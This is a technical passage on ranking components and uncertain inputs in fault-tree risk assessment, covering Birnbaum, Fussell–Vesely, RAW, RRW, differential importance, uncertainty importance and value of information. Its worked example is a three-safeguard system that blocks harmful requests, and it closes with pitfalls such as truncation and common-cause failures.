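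Tsanakas and Millossovich (2016), in *Sensitivity analysis using risk measures*, start from a summary of the tail, either a quantile or the average loss beyond it. They stretch one input by a tiny percentage in every run and calculate how fast the summary changes. For the average loss beyond a quantile q, the sensitivity is

Sᵢ = E[Xᵢ × ∂Y/∂Xᵢ | Y > q].

Their example is an insurer with two lines of business. Claims in the first average 153 with a standard deviation of 44 and a heavier tail, and claims in the second average 200 with a standard deviation of 10. The insurer's result is more sensitive to the second line at most levels of loss, but more sensitive to the first above about the 90th percentile. A 1% rise in the first line's claims raises the average of the worst 1% of losses by 0.59%, compared with 0.42% for the second.

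Tsanakas and Millossovich advise against relying on a single quantile. The insurer's reinsurance pays for claims between 380 and 410, so a small rise in claims within that range usually costs the insurer nothing. A quantile in that range would make both lines look harmless.

In a pure product, all the factors tie on this measure, as they do on elasticity. Tsanakas and Millossovich's method can still separate them, because it splits each sensitivity into a part due to the input's mean and a part due to its deviations from the mean. The second part measures the effect of a small reduction in the input's variability. In the Pareto example, moving every value of the Pareto factor 1% closer to its mean lowers the average of the worst 1% of losses by 0.84%. Doing the same to the lognormal factor lowers it by 0.39%.

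### Choosing what to report

The choice of measure should follow from the decision, and in the Pareto example it reverses the ranking:

| Purpose | Measure | Pareto factor | Lognormal factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow the estimate to within a factor of ten | Share of log-variance | 31% | 69% |
| Find what would most change beliefs about the harm overall | Delta | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| Judge whether harm will exceed $100 million | Average change in that chance | 0.55 points | 0.34 points |
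| Limit the average of the worst 1% of losses | Fall after a 1% move towards the mean | 0.84% | 0.39% |

PAWN is a reasonable substitute for delta when densities are hard to estimate, and HSIC is a useful check for dependence in samples of a few thousand runs. Neither is enough on its own to decide which inputs to drop. The measures in the last two rows need enough runs in the tail. Of 10,000 runs of the Pareto example, only about 31 would exceed $100 million, so an analyst should report the number of runs beyond the limit along with the ranking.

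## Ranking components in a fault tree: Fussell–Vesely, Birnbaum, risk achievement worth and risk reduction worth

Components in a fault tree either work or fail, so engineers can rank them without studying whole distributions. For each component, they compare the present risk, the risk if the component were certain to fail, and the risk if it were certain to work. Four common measures use these comparisons: Birnbaum importance, Fussell–Vesely importance (FV), risk achievement worth (RAW) and risk reduction worth (RRW). As the safeguard example showed, such measures can rank the same components in opposite orders.

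### Definitions and origins

Let R be the current risk, here the probability of the top event, and let q be one component's failure probability. R⁺ is the risk if that component is certain to fail, and R⁻ is the risk if it is certain to work. For filter B in the safeguard example, q is 0.05, R is 0.005995, R⁺ is 0.1009 and R⁻ is 0.001.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum | R⁺ − R⁻ | How far the outcome depends on the component | Test the logic of the tree |
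| RAW | R⁺ ÷ R | Factor by which risk rises if the component fails | Choose what to protect |
| RRW | R ÷ R⁻ | Factor by which risk falls if the component is perfect | Choose what to improve |
| FV | (R − R⁻) ÷ R | Share of the risk that passes through the component | Choose what to improve |

Birnbaum's 1969 measure is the rate at which the top event's probability rises with q. Haugen and Rausand show in *Importance of Basic Events* why this rate equals R⁺ − R⁻ when failures are independent. The present risk is a weighted average of the two, R = qR⁺ + (1 − q)R⁻, so it rises by R⁺ − R⁻ for each unit of q. This difference is also the probability that the component is critical, meaning that, given the state of the rest of the system, this component alone determines whether the top event occurs. Filter B is critical when access control A works and monitor C has failed, which has probability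 0.999 × 0.1 = 0.0999.

A component's Birnbaum importance doesn't depend on its own failure probability. This makes the measure useful for checking a tree, although Haugen and Rausand mention it as a possible weakness. A single point of failure should score close to 1, and a component with a good backup close to 0. If someone had joined B and C with an OR gate by mistake, B would score 0.90 instead of 0.10, and the analyst would know to look at that gate. Haugen and Rausand also suggest calculating Birnbaum importance from rough failure probabilities first, then looking for good data mainly on the components that score highest.

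Without failure data, an analyst can set every probability to one half, so that the scores depend only on the structure of the tree. In the safeguard example, A then has a Birnbaum importance of 0.75, and B and C have 0.25 each. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip (1981), in *On the Relation of Various Reliability Measures to Each Other*, point out that Birnbaum importance calculated this way is the same as the Banzhaf value, a measure of voting power from game theory. They also found the Shapley value in reliability engineering, where it is the chance that a given component's failure is the one that brings the system down, if components fail one after another, every order is equally likely, and nobody repairs anything. A's failure brings the system down in four of the six possible orders, and B's and C's in one each.

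Vesely and colleagues introduced risk achievement worth and risk reduction worth in 1983, in a study of how much a reactor's containment and safety functions contribute to safety. According to *Basic Relation between RAW and RRW and Some of Its Implications* (Vrbanić, Basić and Samanta, 2018), Vesely's group defined each worth both as a ratio and as a difference. The differences are R⁺ − R for achievement and R − R⁻ for reduction, and they add up to Birnbaum importance. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip had described both differences in 1981. They thought the reduction would suit someone defending a system or upgrading selected parts of it, and the increase might interest a saboteur.

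FV dates from the 1970s. *How to Hand-Calculate System Reliability and Safety Characteristics* (Fussell, 1975) gave engineers a simple way to calculate a system's reliability and the importance of its components. Lambert called the measure the "Vesely-Fussell" definition the same year. In its original form, FV is the probability that at least one minimal cut set containing the component has failed, given that the system has failed. The formula in the table differs slightly from this.

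### What a manager should do with the rankings

The safeguard example gives these values:

| Component | Failure probability | Birnbaum | FV | RAW | RRW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control A | 0.001 | 0.995 | 0.17 | 167 | 1.20 |
| Filter B | 0.05 | 0.0999 | 0.83 | 16.8 | 6.0 |
| Monitor C | 0.1 | 0.0500 | 0.83 | 8.5 | 6.0 |

A ranks first on Birnbaum and RAW and last on FV and RRW. A manager should therefore protect A and improve B or C.

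Protecting A means keeping it as reliable as it is now by testing it regularly, setting an alarm for when it stops working, repairing it quickly and changing it carefully. If harmful requests arrive at a steady rate, one hour with A down lets through as many of them as 167 hours (about a week) of normal operation. An hour without B lets through as many as about 17 normal hours, and an hour without C as many as about 8.5. If the operator has to take one of the three offline for maintenance, C is the best choice.

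Money for lowering the risk should go to B or C, because A already fails so rarely. B and C have the same FV and RRW, so the cheaper improvement is the better choice. The manager shouldn't expect the full gain from both, though, because they belong to the same cut set. If B never failed, improving C would not lower the risk any further. The three FV values add up to 1.83 rather than 1 because this shared cut set counts toward both B and C. RRW is also an upper limit on the gain, because no real upgrade makes a component perfect.

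Vesely and Davis (1985), in *Two Measures of Risk Importance and Their Application*, found the same divergence in studies of real nuclear plants. The equipment and human actions that mattered most for reducing risk were not necessarily those that mattered most for keeping it from rising, and the worths varied by orders of magnitude within a single plant. In nuclear regulation, FV and RAW are commonly used together and Birnbaum only occasionally, according to the NRC's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments*.

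A high RAW can also be a reason to change the design. Vrbanić and colleagues compare two ways of lowering the risk from a component: making it more reliable or giving it a backup. To halve A's contribution, the operator could halve A's failure probability to 0.0005, or leave A alone and add an independent backup that fails half the time. Either change reduces the total to about 0.0055. But making A more reliable raises its RAW to 182, while adding the backup lowers it to 91, because a failure of A then lets through about half of harmful requests instead of all of them. If the two options cost about the same, even a poor backup is the better choice.

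### How the four measures are related

All four measures come from one straight line. Laitonen and Niemelä, in *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*, who work at Finland's nuclear safety regulator, write the risk as

R = aq + b,

where aq covers the cut sets that contain the component and b covers all the others. Setting q to 1 gives R⁺ = a + b, and setting it to 0 gives R⁻ = b. Birnbaum importance is therefore a, and the other measures follow from it:

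FV = 1 − 1/RRW = Birnbaum × q ÷ R

RAW = 1 + Birnbaum × (1 − q) ÷ R.

For filter B, FV is 0.0999 × 0.05 ÷ 0.005995 = 0.83, and RAW is 1 + 0.0999 × 0.95 ÷ 0.005995 = 16.8.

FV and RRW always rank components in the same order, so reporting both adds no information about the ranking. FV is also the elasticity of the risk with respect to q, which is why its values for A, B and C match the elasticities of 0.17 and 0.83 found earlier.

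Combining the two formulas gives RAW = 1 + FV × (1/q − 1), so an analyst can calculate a component's RAW from its failure probability and FV without seeing the fault tree. The formula also means that RAW cannot exceed 1/q, as Vrbanić and colleagues note. Monitor C fails one time in ten, so its RAW cannot exceed 10, however much the system depends on it. Only reliable components can have a very high RAW, because the present risk already includes the frequent failures of unreliable ones.

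Laitonen and Niemelä prefer to plot Birnbaum importance against failure probability instead of RAW against FV. In their example, a water line with one pump, one valve and one pipe fails with probability 0.0101. Adding a second pump and valve lowers that to about 0.00002. The pipe still fails once in 100,000 demands and still stops the flow when it does, so its Birnbaum importance stays at 1. But its RAW rises from 99 to about 47,000 and its FV from 0.1% to 47%, because both measures divide by the line's total failure probability, which has fallen almost 500-fold.

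The new FV is correct, since the pipe now accounts for nearly half of the remaining risk and is sensible to improve next. But someone comparing charts from before and after the upgrade could easily conclude that the pipe had become more dangerous. Laitonen and Niemelä's chart avoids this because a component moves on it only if its own reliability or the protection around it has changed. Such a chart is therefore suited to comparing designs, while FV is useful for choosing what to improve within one design.

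Some fault trees include a frequency, such as the number of times a year that a plant loses outside power. The Birnbaum importance of a frequency has different units from that of a failure probability, so the two aren't comparable. RAW is calculated by setting an input to 1, but Vrbanić and colleagues point out that a frequency of 1 means once per unit of time, not certainty. FV has no units and works for both frequencies and probabilities.

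### Two measures with the same name

"Fussell–Vesely" can mean either the original cut-set version or the fractional contribution, (R − R⁻) ÷ R, which is also called criticality importance. Bäckström, Krcal and Wang (2024) report in *Importance Assessment in PSA with Advanced Calculation Approaches* that analysts sometimes use "Fussell–Vesely" and "fractional contribution" interchangeably.

In the safeguard example, the cut-set version gives 0.1668 for A and 0.8340 for B and C, while the fractional version gives 0.1660 and 0.8332. They differ because both cut sets occasionally fail on the same request. B is then part of a failed cut set, but a working B would not have stopped the request, because A had failed too. Only the cut-set version counts this case towards B. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip explain that the two versions are nearly identical for safety systems, where the chance of two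 cut sets failing together is negligible.

The two versions differ more when failures are common. Bäckström and colleagues consider a system of three components that fails when any two of them fail. If each component fails 10% of the time, its Fussell–Vesely importance is 68% in the cut-set version and 64% in the fractional version. If each fails half the time, the figures are 75% and 50%. An analyst modelling weak safeguards, which may fail more often than nuclear equipment, should therefore state which version the results use.

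Bäckström and colleagues recommend the fractional version for setting priorities, mainly because it has a clear meaning. It is the fraction by which the risk rises if the component's failure probability doubles. Doubling B's failure probability from 0.05 to 0.1, for example, raises the total risk by 83%. Haugen and Rausand recommend it for deciding what to repair first, because it is also the probability that repairing this one component would restore a failed system.

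### Groups and pairs of components

In practice, one change often affects several components. One maintenance contract may cover every pump in a plant, and one pump may appear in the tree as several basic events, such as failing to start and failing to keep running. The four measures are awkward for such groups. B and C each have an FV of 0.83, and their FV as a pair is also 0.83. Their individual RAW values are 16.8 and 8.5, but the RAW when both are down is 167. Borgonovo (2006), in *Differential, Criticality and Birnbaum Importance Measures*, explains that Birnbaum importance has no valid extension to groups, because a partial derivative describes a change in only one variable.

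Borgonovo and Apostolakis (2001), in *A new importance measure for risk-informed decision making*, proposed the differential importance measure (DIM) to solve this problem. Suppose every failure probability changes slightly, by an amount Δq that may differ between components. Each component's DIM is its share of the resulting change in risk:

DIM = (Birnbaum × Δq) ÷ (sum of Birnbaum × Δq over all components).

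A component's differential importance measure (DIM) is its share of the total change in risk when the components' probabilities change slightly. The shares add up to 100%, and a group's share is the sum of its members' shares. The analyst has to state how large the changes are relative to one another, because this affects the ranking. Equal absolute changes give the same ranking as Birnbaum importance, and equal percentage changes give the same ranking as fractional Fussell–Vesely importance.

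| | Equal absolute changes | Equal percentage changes |
|---|---|---|
| Access control A | 86.9% | 9.1% |
| Filter B | 8.7% | 45.5% |
| Monitor C | 4.4% | 45.5% |
| B and C together | 13.1% | 90.9% |

Equal percentage changes are usually the more realistic assumption when failure probabilities differ widely. A training programme might cut every failure probability by a tenth, but it could hardly take 0.001 off each, since A would then never fail and C would barely change. The choice of assumption can change the order of a long list. Borgonovo compared 20 basic events from a nuclear plant model, using made-up failure probabilities. The event that ranked first for equal percentage changes ranked seventh for equal absolute changes, and the one that had ranked 15th came first.

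DIM is additive because it covers only small changes, for which interactions between components are negligible. For large changes, an analyst also needs joint importance, which Borgonovo (2022), in *Reliability Importance Measures*, traces to 1993 work by Hong and Li. The joint importance of two components is the second derivative of the risk with respect to both failure probabilities, which is the rate at which one component's Birnbaum importance changes as the other's failure probability rises.

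The joint importance of B and C is 0.999. It is positive because B and C back each other up, so each matters more as the other becomes less reliable. The joint importance of A and B is −0.1, because B matters less if A has probably failed anyway.

If B and C both fail, the risk rises from 0.006 to 1. B's failure alone would add 0.095 and C's alone would add 0.045, so the remaining 0.854 of the increase comes from losing both at once. An operator who planned maintenance from the separate figures would badly underestimate the risk of taking both out of service at the same time.

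### How software calculates the measures

Software usually works from the list of minimal cut sets, so it doesn't have to solve the whole tree again for each component. In the simplest method, it first multiplies the probabilities within each cut set and adds up the results, which gives 0.006 for the safeguard example. The calculation for filter B then has three steps:

1. Add up the cut sets that contain B, which gives aq = 0.005, and those that don't, which gives b = 0.001.
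2. Divide aq by B's failure probability to get its Birnbaum importance, 0.005 ÷ 0.05 = 0.1.
3. Calculate FV as 0.005 ÷ 0.006 = 0.83, RRW as 0.006 ÷ 0.001 = 6, and RAW as (0.1 + 0.001) ÷ 0.006 = 16.8.

The same steps give a risk of 1 + 0.005 = 1.005 when access control A has failed, but a probability can't exceed 1. Adding cut set probabilities is accurate only when every cut set is unlikely, and assuming that a component has failed breaks that condition. The correct method is to mark A as failed and simplify the list of cut sets before recalculating. A's failure is enough to cause the top event, so the other cut set drops out and the risk is exactly 1. Skipping the simplification makes little difference here, with a RAW of 167.5 instead of 166.8, but the error grows when several events change together. Borgonovo gives the example of a component with three failure modes, any of which stops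 the system. Without the simplification, two of those modes have a combined Birnbaum importance of 2, which is impossible because Birnbaum importance is a difference between two probabilities.

More exact programs convert the cut sets into a binary decision diagram, which follows each component's two possible states in turn and so counts overlapping cut sets only once. Bäckström and colleagues describe such a method in the commercial program RiskSpectrum. The method recalculates the list of cut sets with the component's value set to 0 and then to 1.

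Some sources invert the risk reduction ratio, so it helps to check which form the output uses. RiskSpectrum calls RAW the "risk increase factor" and reports a "risk decrease factor" of R⁻ ÷ R, the inverse of the RRW defined here. Borgonovo's 2006 paper uses the name RRW for this inverse ratio. With the inverse ratio, A scores 0.83 and B and C score 0.17, so the components most worth improving have the lowest values.

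## Contribution to risk and contribution to uncertainty

An input's risk importance is its contribution to the risk itself, and its uncertainty importance is its contribution to the doubt about how large the risk is. Fussell–Vesely importance (FV) and the other component measures leave out this doubt because they treat every failure probability as a known number. An operator may have tested one safeguard thousands of times and have only an expert's guess for another. The tested safeguard can account for most of the risk while adding little doubt about the total, because it fails often and its failure probability is well measured. The other may fail so rarely that it adds little risk, even though the guess at its failure probability could be wrong by a factor of 30.

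### The safeguard example with uncertain probabilities

Suppose the failure probabilities in the safeguard example are uncertain, with their earlier values as means. Nuclear analysts often describe such uncertainty with a lognormal distribution and an error factor, which is the 95th percentile divided by the median. Access control A has an error factor of 30, while filter B and monitor C each have an error factor of 3. The three are independent, and the risk is approximately A + B × C, with a mean of 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.006.

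1. The log-standard deviation is the logarithm of the error factor divided by 1.645. This gives 2.07 for A and 0.67 for B and C.
2. For a lognormal quantity, the variance divided by the squared mean is e^(σ²) − 1, where σ is the log-standard deviation. This gives 70.9 for A and 0.562 for B and C.
3. A alone contributes 0.001² × 70.9 = 7.09 × 10⁻⁵ to the variance of the risk. B alone contributes 0.005² × 0.562 = 1.41 × 10⁻⁵, and so does C.
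4. The interaction of B and C contributes 0.005² × 0.562² = 0.79 × 10⁻⁵.
5. The total is 10.7 × 10⁻⁵, so A supplies 66% of the variance, B and C 13% each, and their interaction 7%.

| Component | Mean | Median | 95th percentile | FV | Share of variance, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control A | 0.001 | 0.00012 | 0.0035 | 17% | 66% |
| Filter B | 0.05 | 0.040 | 0.12 | 83% | 13% |
| Monitor C | 0.1 | 0.080 | 0.24 | 83% | 13% |

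One formula connects the last two columns. The risk is a straight line in each failure probability, so when the inputs are independent,

variance from one input alone = (mean risk × FV × relative standard deviation)²,

where the relative standard deviation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It is 8.4 for A and 0.75 for B. A's FV is a fifth of B's, but its relative uncertainty is 11 times as large. If all three components had the same relative uncertainty, FV would rank them correctly for both purposes.

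The calculation treats 0.001, 0.05 and 0.1 as means. If an analyst had elicited them as medians with the same error factors, the mean risk would be 0.016, and A would contribute 52% of it instead of 17%. Greater uncertainty raises the mean of a lognormal quantity when its median is fixed, so a poorly known component can rank higher for risk as well as for uncertainty.

### How uncertainty importance developed

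The term "uncertainty importance" dates to at least Bier's thesis *A measure of uncertainty importance for components in fault trees* (1983). Ahmed (1986), in *Sensitivity analysis approach for robust probabilistic risk assessment*, ranked components by their effect on both the mean and the variance of the result. Iman and Hora (1990) compared the two variance-based measures described earlier, one on the ordinary scale and one on the logarithmic scale, with a third based on how much the quantiles of the top event's frequency shift. Cho and Yum (1997), in *Development and evaluation of an uncertainty importance measure in fault tree analysis*, defined a measure that also covers groups of basic events.

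The safeguard example shows why Iman and Hora wanted more than one measure. Half of A's variance comes from failure probabilities above about 0.6, which occur about once in 56,000 draws. About 40% of it comes from values above 1, which are impossible for a probability. Capping A at 1 lowers its share of the variance from 66% to 57%.

On the logarithmic scale, A accounts for about 15% of the variance, while B and C together account for about 82%. In 93% of draws, the path through B and C contributes more to the risk than A does, so uncertainty about A usually changes the risk estimate by only a small proportion.

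B and C also affect the quantiles more than A does. The 95th percentile of the risk is about 0.0175. It would fall to 0.016 if a study found that A's failure probability was exactly its mean, and to 0.014 if a study found the same for B. An operator worried about a very unlikely disaster has reason to study A first, but one who wants a narrower 90% range should start with B or C.

### A comparison on a reactor model

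In *Comparison of Importance Measures and Global Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in PSA* (2003), Borgonovo, Apostolakis and colleagues asked whether the elements that matter most to the risk also contribute most to the uncertainty. (PSA, or probabilistic safety assessment, is another name for probabilistic risk assessment.) They studied the accident sequence that begins with a large loss of coolant, using a model of the Advanced Test Reactor, a US research reactor.

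The comparison was difficult because standard software calculates importance for basic events, while the uncertainty is often about a parameter that several events share. For example, two identical pumps share one failure rate, so if that rate is higher than the analyst thinks, both pumps are less reliable than expected. Borgonovo and colleagues showed that because of this shared uncertainty, called epistemic dependence, the uncertainty analysis has to be done on parameters. They therefore compared the rankings in two ways: indirectly, using importance measures for basic events, and directly, using FV and the differential importance measure (DIM) for parameters.

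Shared parameters can reverse the ranking. Suppose the estimates for B and C come from the same set of tests, so that C's failure probability is always exactly twice B's. The mean risk rises from 0.006 to 0.0088 because the two probabilities tend to be high together. The parameter behind B and C accounts for 81% of the variance, and A for only 19%. An analyst who sampled B and C separately would have directed the research money to A.

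Moving from events to parameters also limits the choice of measure. Risk achievement worth (RAW) assumes that something has failed, so it doesn't apply to a failure rate. FV still applies, but it can fail to distinguish between parameters. *Epistemic Uncertainty in the Ranking and Categorization of Probabilistic Safety Assessment Model* (2008) gives the example of three rates that all appear in a model's only term, so each has an FV of 1. DIM assigns them importance in proportion to their values, so rates in the ratio 1 to 2 to 3 would get 17%, 33% and 50%.

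Antoniano-Villalobos, Borgonovo and Siriwardena (2018) later used the same reactor sequence to test the independence assumption. In *Which parameters are important?*, they measured how the expected risk responds to the parameters of the input distributions. The way those distributions were parameterised notably changed which parameters mattered and whether increasing a parameter raised or lowered the expected risk.

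### Importance measures that average over the doubt

If failure probabilities are uncertain, so are the importance measures calculated from them. An analyst can recalculate the measures in every Monte Carlo draw and count how often one component outranks another. In the safeguard example with independent inputs, B has a higher FV than A in 93% of draws, so that ranking is fairly secure. A has a higher RAW than B in practically every draw. The 2008 paper collects these pairwise probabilities in a matrix and also calculates the probability that each component belongs in a given safety category.

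A manager who wants one number per component needs an average, which can be calculated in two ways. Averaging A's RAW over all the draws gives about 390. Dividing the average risk with A failed by the average present risk gives 167, the same as before. The first figure is higher because draws with a very low present risk produce very large ratios.

Borgonovo and Smith, in *Composite Multilinearity, Epistemic Uncertainty and Risk Achievement Worth*, use the ratio of averages and call it epistemic RAW:

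epistemic RAW = expected risk, given that the component has failed ÷ expected risk.

It equals ordinary RAW when the failure probabilities share no parameters, the beliefs about them are independent, and the base-case values are the means. The last condition is easy to break by accident. In Borgonovo and Smith's example of three backups, the system fails with probability 0.036 at the base-case values. When they made the failure rates uncertain and matched the mean rates to the base case, the expected failure probability fell to 0.012. Matching the mean failure probabilities instead, as the condition requires, restored the original figure.

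Learning that a component has failed is also evidence about its failure probability, and about any other probability that depends on the same data. If B and C share their data and B has failed, the expected failure probability of C rises from 0.1 to 0.156. The definition of epistemic RAW includes this update, but Borgonovo and Smith note that analysts don't usually make it in practice. It makes a considerable difference here:

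| Component | Independent inputs | B and C share data, no update | B and C share data, with update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control A | 167 | 113 | 113 |
| Filter B | 16.8 | 11.5 | 17.8 |
| Monitor C | 8.5 | 5.8 | 9.0 |

Borgonovo and Smith also calculated epistemic RAW for the NASA lunar mission model described earlier, using 10,000 draws. With independent inputs, the two versions of RAW agreed apart from sampling error. With shared data, the RAW of one event rose from 10.6 to 15.9. Of the 872 events, 479 had no effect on the risk under either version, and 51 were single points of failure, which tied for first place under both. The ranks of 322 of the other 342 events changed, by an average of 13 places.

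The paper concludes that the ranking of the most important events is robust, because the two rankings had a correlation of 0.99 when the top places were given extra weight. But the tie at the top follows from the definitions. The system is certain to fail if any single point of failure fails, so all 51 of them get the highest possible score whatever the uncertainty. The result is therefore less reassuring for a nuclear plant, which has more backups and fewer single points of failure.

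### Engineering money and research money

The usual rule is to spend engineering money according to risk importance and research money according to uncertainty importance. In the safeguard example, with independent inputs and the variance in ordinary units, the operator would improve B or C and collect data on A. *Sensitivity, Uncertainty, and Importance Analysis of a Risk Assessment* (Andsten and Vaurio, 1992), a plant study, used importance measures to inform decisions about safety improvements, training and test intervals, and uncertainty importance to identify areas that needed development.

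The research half of the rule fails when no finding about an input could change the decision. Suppose the operator will run the service only if the mean risk is at most 4 in 1,000. The design's mean risk is 6 in 1,000, so the operator would reject it. Even if research proved that A never fails, the path through B and C would leave the risk at 5 in 1,000, and the operator would still reject the design. Research on A therefore has no value for this decision, although A contributes two-thirds of the variance. Finding that B fails less than 3% of the time would reverse the decision, and the chance of finding this is one in three.

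With the earlier limit of 1 in 100, the design passes, and research matters only if it brings bad news:

| Component | Share of variance, alone | Chance that learning its value changes the decision: limit 1 in 100 | Limit 4 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control A | 66% | 3.5% | 0% |
| Filter B | 13% | 11% | 33% |
| Monitor C | 13% | 11% | 33% |

The value of the research also depends on how bad the news could be, not just on the chance that it changes the decision, and bad news about A tends to be worse. Suppose the operator considers rejecting the design exactly as bad as running it at the limit of 1 in 100. Learning A's true value would then be worth 4.3 fewer successful harmful requests per 10,000 on average, and learning B's would be worth 4.5. The two are almost equally valuable to study, although their shares of the variance differ by a factor of five.

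Value of information, the expected improvement in a decision from learning an input's true value, handles all these cases. Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, point out that it can express the benefit of removing uncertainty about an input in euros, which a research manager can compare with the cost of a study. Borgonovo and Cillo (2017), in *Deciding with Thresholds*, used the same idea to build an importance measure for basic events that is zero for any event that can't change the decision. Youngblood, Arcieri and colleagues (2003), in *Formal Methods of Decision Analysis Applied to Prioritization of Research*, a report for the NRC, likewise treat setting research priorities as a special case of decision-making. Calculating value of information need not take much extra work, since Borgonovo, Hazen and Plischke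 (2013), in *A Common Rationale for Global Sensitivity Analysis*, show that one sampling design can estimate variance-based, density-based and information-value measures together.

Research may also leave some uncertainty about an input. Uncertainty importance assumes that a study can establish an input's exact value, which *Distributional sensitivity analysis* (2015) calls optimistic. A test of 1,000 harmful requests would produce about 50 failures of filter B, enough to estimate its failure rate to within about 14%. The same test would produce about one failure of access control A, so estimating A's failure rate as precisely would take about 50,000 requests.

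An engineering change can sometimes reduce uncertainty more cheaply than research. The backup for A considered earlier, which fails half the time, would lower the mean risk by only 8%, but it would halve A's contribution in every draw. That would cut A's variance by three-quarters and the total variance by half. An operator who looked only at FV would overlook this option.

The engineering half of the rule can also mislead, because a component's share of today's risk may be a poor guide to the effect of a proposed change. Zhu (2004), in *Criteria for Assessing the Quality of Nuclear Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, studied a proposal to let a reactor's cooling-water pumps stay out of service for 100 hours instead of 25. Two events in which a pair of pumps fails from a common cause had fairly low FV and RAW, so an analyst might have left them out of the model. Without them, the model greatly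 underestimated the increase in core damage frequency from the longer outages.

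## How component rankings go wrong

Rankings of fault tree components can mislead in several ways besides the one in Zhu's study. Some come from how the measures work, and others from the model or the software.

### RAW barely depends on a component's own reliability

Risk achievement worth (RAW) is the risk with a component assumed failed, divided by the present risk. The component's own failure probability affects only the present risk, often only slightly. If access control A in the safeguard example failed 100 times less often, its RAW would rise only from 167 to 200, while its Fussell–Vesely importance (FV) would fall from 17% to 0.2%. In the single water line that Laitonen and Niemelä analysed, the pump fails a thousand times as often as the pipe, yet pump, valve and pipe all have a RAW of 99.

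Tied RAW values for very different parts are a sign of this problem. A manager who reads the RAW ranking as a list of weak points might replace the pipe, which accounts for 0.1% of the line's failures, and leave the pump, which accounts for 99%. Printing each component's failure probability or FV beside its RAW prevents this mistake.

### Truncation can erase a component

A large fault tree can have too many minimal cut sets to handle, so software truncates the list by discarding those with a probability below a chosen limit. Choi and Cho, in *Evaluation of Truncation Error in Minimal Cut Set-Based Fault Tree Analysis*, point out that analysts then calculate both the risk and the importance measures from an incomplete list. Truncation may hardly change the total risk even when it greatly changes one component's importance score.

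Suppose a harmful request in the safeguard example also succeeds if account database D becomes corrupted (probability 1 in a million) and alarm E misses it (probability 0.1). This cut set has a probability of 1 in 10 million, so a truncation limit of 1 in a million removes it and lowers the total risk by less than 0.002%. But corruption of D would raise the risk to about 0.105, which gives D a RAW of 17.6, slightly above filter B's 16.8. Software that calculates RAW from the remaining cut sets would instead give D a RAW of 1, the score of a component with no effect, because D no longer appears in any of them.

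Duflot, Bérenguer and colleagues (2009), in *A min cut-set-wise truncation procedure for importance measures computation*, therefore argue that analysts should re-examine a truncation method designed for the total before using it for importance measures. Reliable components need the lowest limits. For D, the limit would have to be about 6 in a billion to keep every cut set that could by itself add 1 to its RAW. The analyst can lower the limit in steps until no new components enter the ranking. If only a few components are very reliable, it may be quicker to mark each one as failed before generating the cut sets. This makes its cut sets more probable, so they are less likely to fall below the limit.

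### One component, several basic events

When components can fail from a shared cause, software usually splits each component's failure into a separate part and one or more shared parts. This spreads the component's importance over several lines of the ranking.

Suppose a faulty update can disable filter B and monitor C together, with a probability of 0.002. The analyst lowers the probabilities of B and C failing separately to 0.048 and 0.098, which keeps their overall failure probabilities at about 0.05 and 0.1. The total risk becomes 0.0077. B's separate failure has an FV of 61% and the shared failure has an FV of 26%. Together they give B's true importance, 87%, so someone who looked up only the separate failure would miss almost a third of it. Bäckström and colleagues reported in 2024 that RiskSpectrum calculated the fractional version of FV only for the separate failure.

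The remedy for FV is to add up the scores of all the component's basic events, including the shared ones. US industry guidance requires this, according to Park, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Review of SMR Risk Importance for Risk-informed Safety Classification*. RAW scores don't add up in this way, and the analyst has to decide what B's failure implies about C. Bäckström, He and colleagues (2026), in *Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications*, describe three options, which give very different results here:

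| Treatment | Probability of the shared failure once B has failed | RAW of B |
|---|---|---|
| No CCF (common cause failure) | 0.002, as before | 13 |
| Conditional CCF | 0.002 ÷ 0.05 = 0.04 | 18 |
| Full CCF | 1 | 130 |

With the third treatment, B ties with access control A. The first treatment suits a failure known to be confined to B, such as an engineer switching it off. The second suits a breakdown that might have a shared cause. The third suits a calculation that removes a whole system, but it exaggerates the effect of losing one component. Bäckström and colleagues don't measure how often the choice of treatment changes the order of components in a real plant, so an analyst should state which treatment the ranking uses and check whether another would change the decision.

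### Small importances that do not stay small together

Relaxing the testing of one unimportant component adds little risk, but operators often use a ranking to relax the testing of every component at the bottom of the list at once. Suppose the service in the safeguard example also has 100 minor checks in 50 pairs. Each check fails with probability 0.001, and a harmful request succeeds if both checks in any pair fail. The total risk is 0.00604. Each check has an FV of 0.016% and a RAW of 1.16, so all 100 look unimportant.

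If less testing made one check fail ten times as often, the risk would rise by 0.15%. If it did the same to all 100 checks, the risk would rise by 81%, to 0.011, which is above the operator's limit of 0.01. Multiplying the rise for one check by 100 gives only 15%, because a pair fails 100 times as often when both of its checks become ten times less reliable. No measure that changes one component at a time includes this effect.

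The analyst can fix this by running the model once more with every component due for relaxation made less reliable at the same time. It is often difficult to estimate how much less reliable they will become, but the analyst can instead calculate how much less reliable they would have to be for the risk to reach the limit. In this example, the checks would have to fail about nine times as often as they do now.

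### A cautious estimate for one hazard hides the others

Because FV and RAW both divide by the total risk, exaggerating one hazard, such as fire or earthquakes in a nuclear model, lowers the scores of components that matter only for other hazards. Bäckström and colleagues describe an earthquake that causes either a large loss of coolant or only a turbine trip. If the calculation for the trip doesn't exclude earthquakes that cause the loss of coolant, the model counts those earthquakes twice.

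Suppose a stolen administrator's password also lets a harmful request through. A realistic probability is 0.001, but the analyst has little data and cautiously enters 0.05.

| Failure | FV, realistic | FV, cautious | RAW, realistic | RAW, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control A | 14% | 1.7% | 143 | 18 |
| Filter B | 71% | 8.5% | 14.6 | 2.6 |
| Monitor C | 71% | 8.5% | 7.4 | 1.8 |
| Stolen password | 14% | 89% | 143 | 18 |

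A, B and C keep their order, but comparing their scores with a fixed cut-off gives a misleading result. C's RAW drops below 2, a common cut-off, although nothing about C has changed. Birnbaum importance, which is a difference and not a ratio, changes much less. B's falls only from 0.100 to 0.095. An analyst can also rank the components separately for each hazard, so that a cautious fire model affects only the fire ranking.

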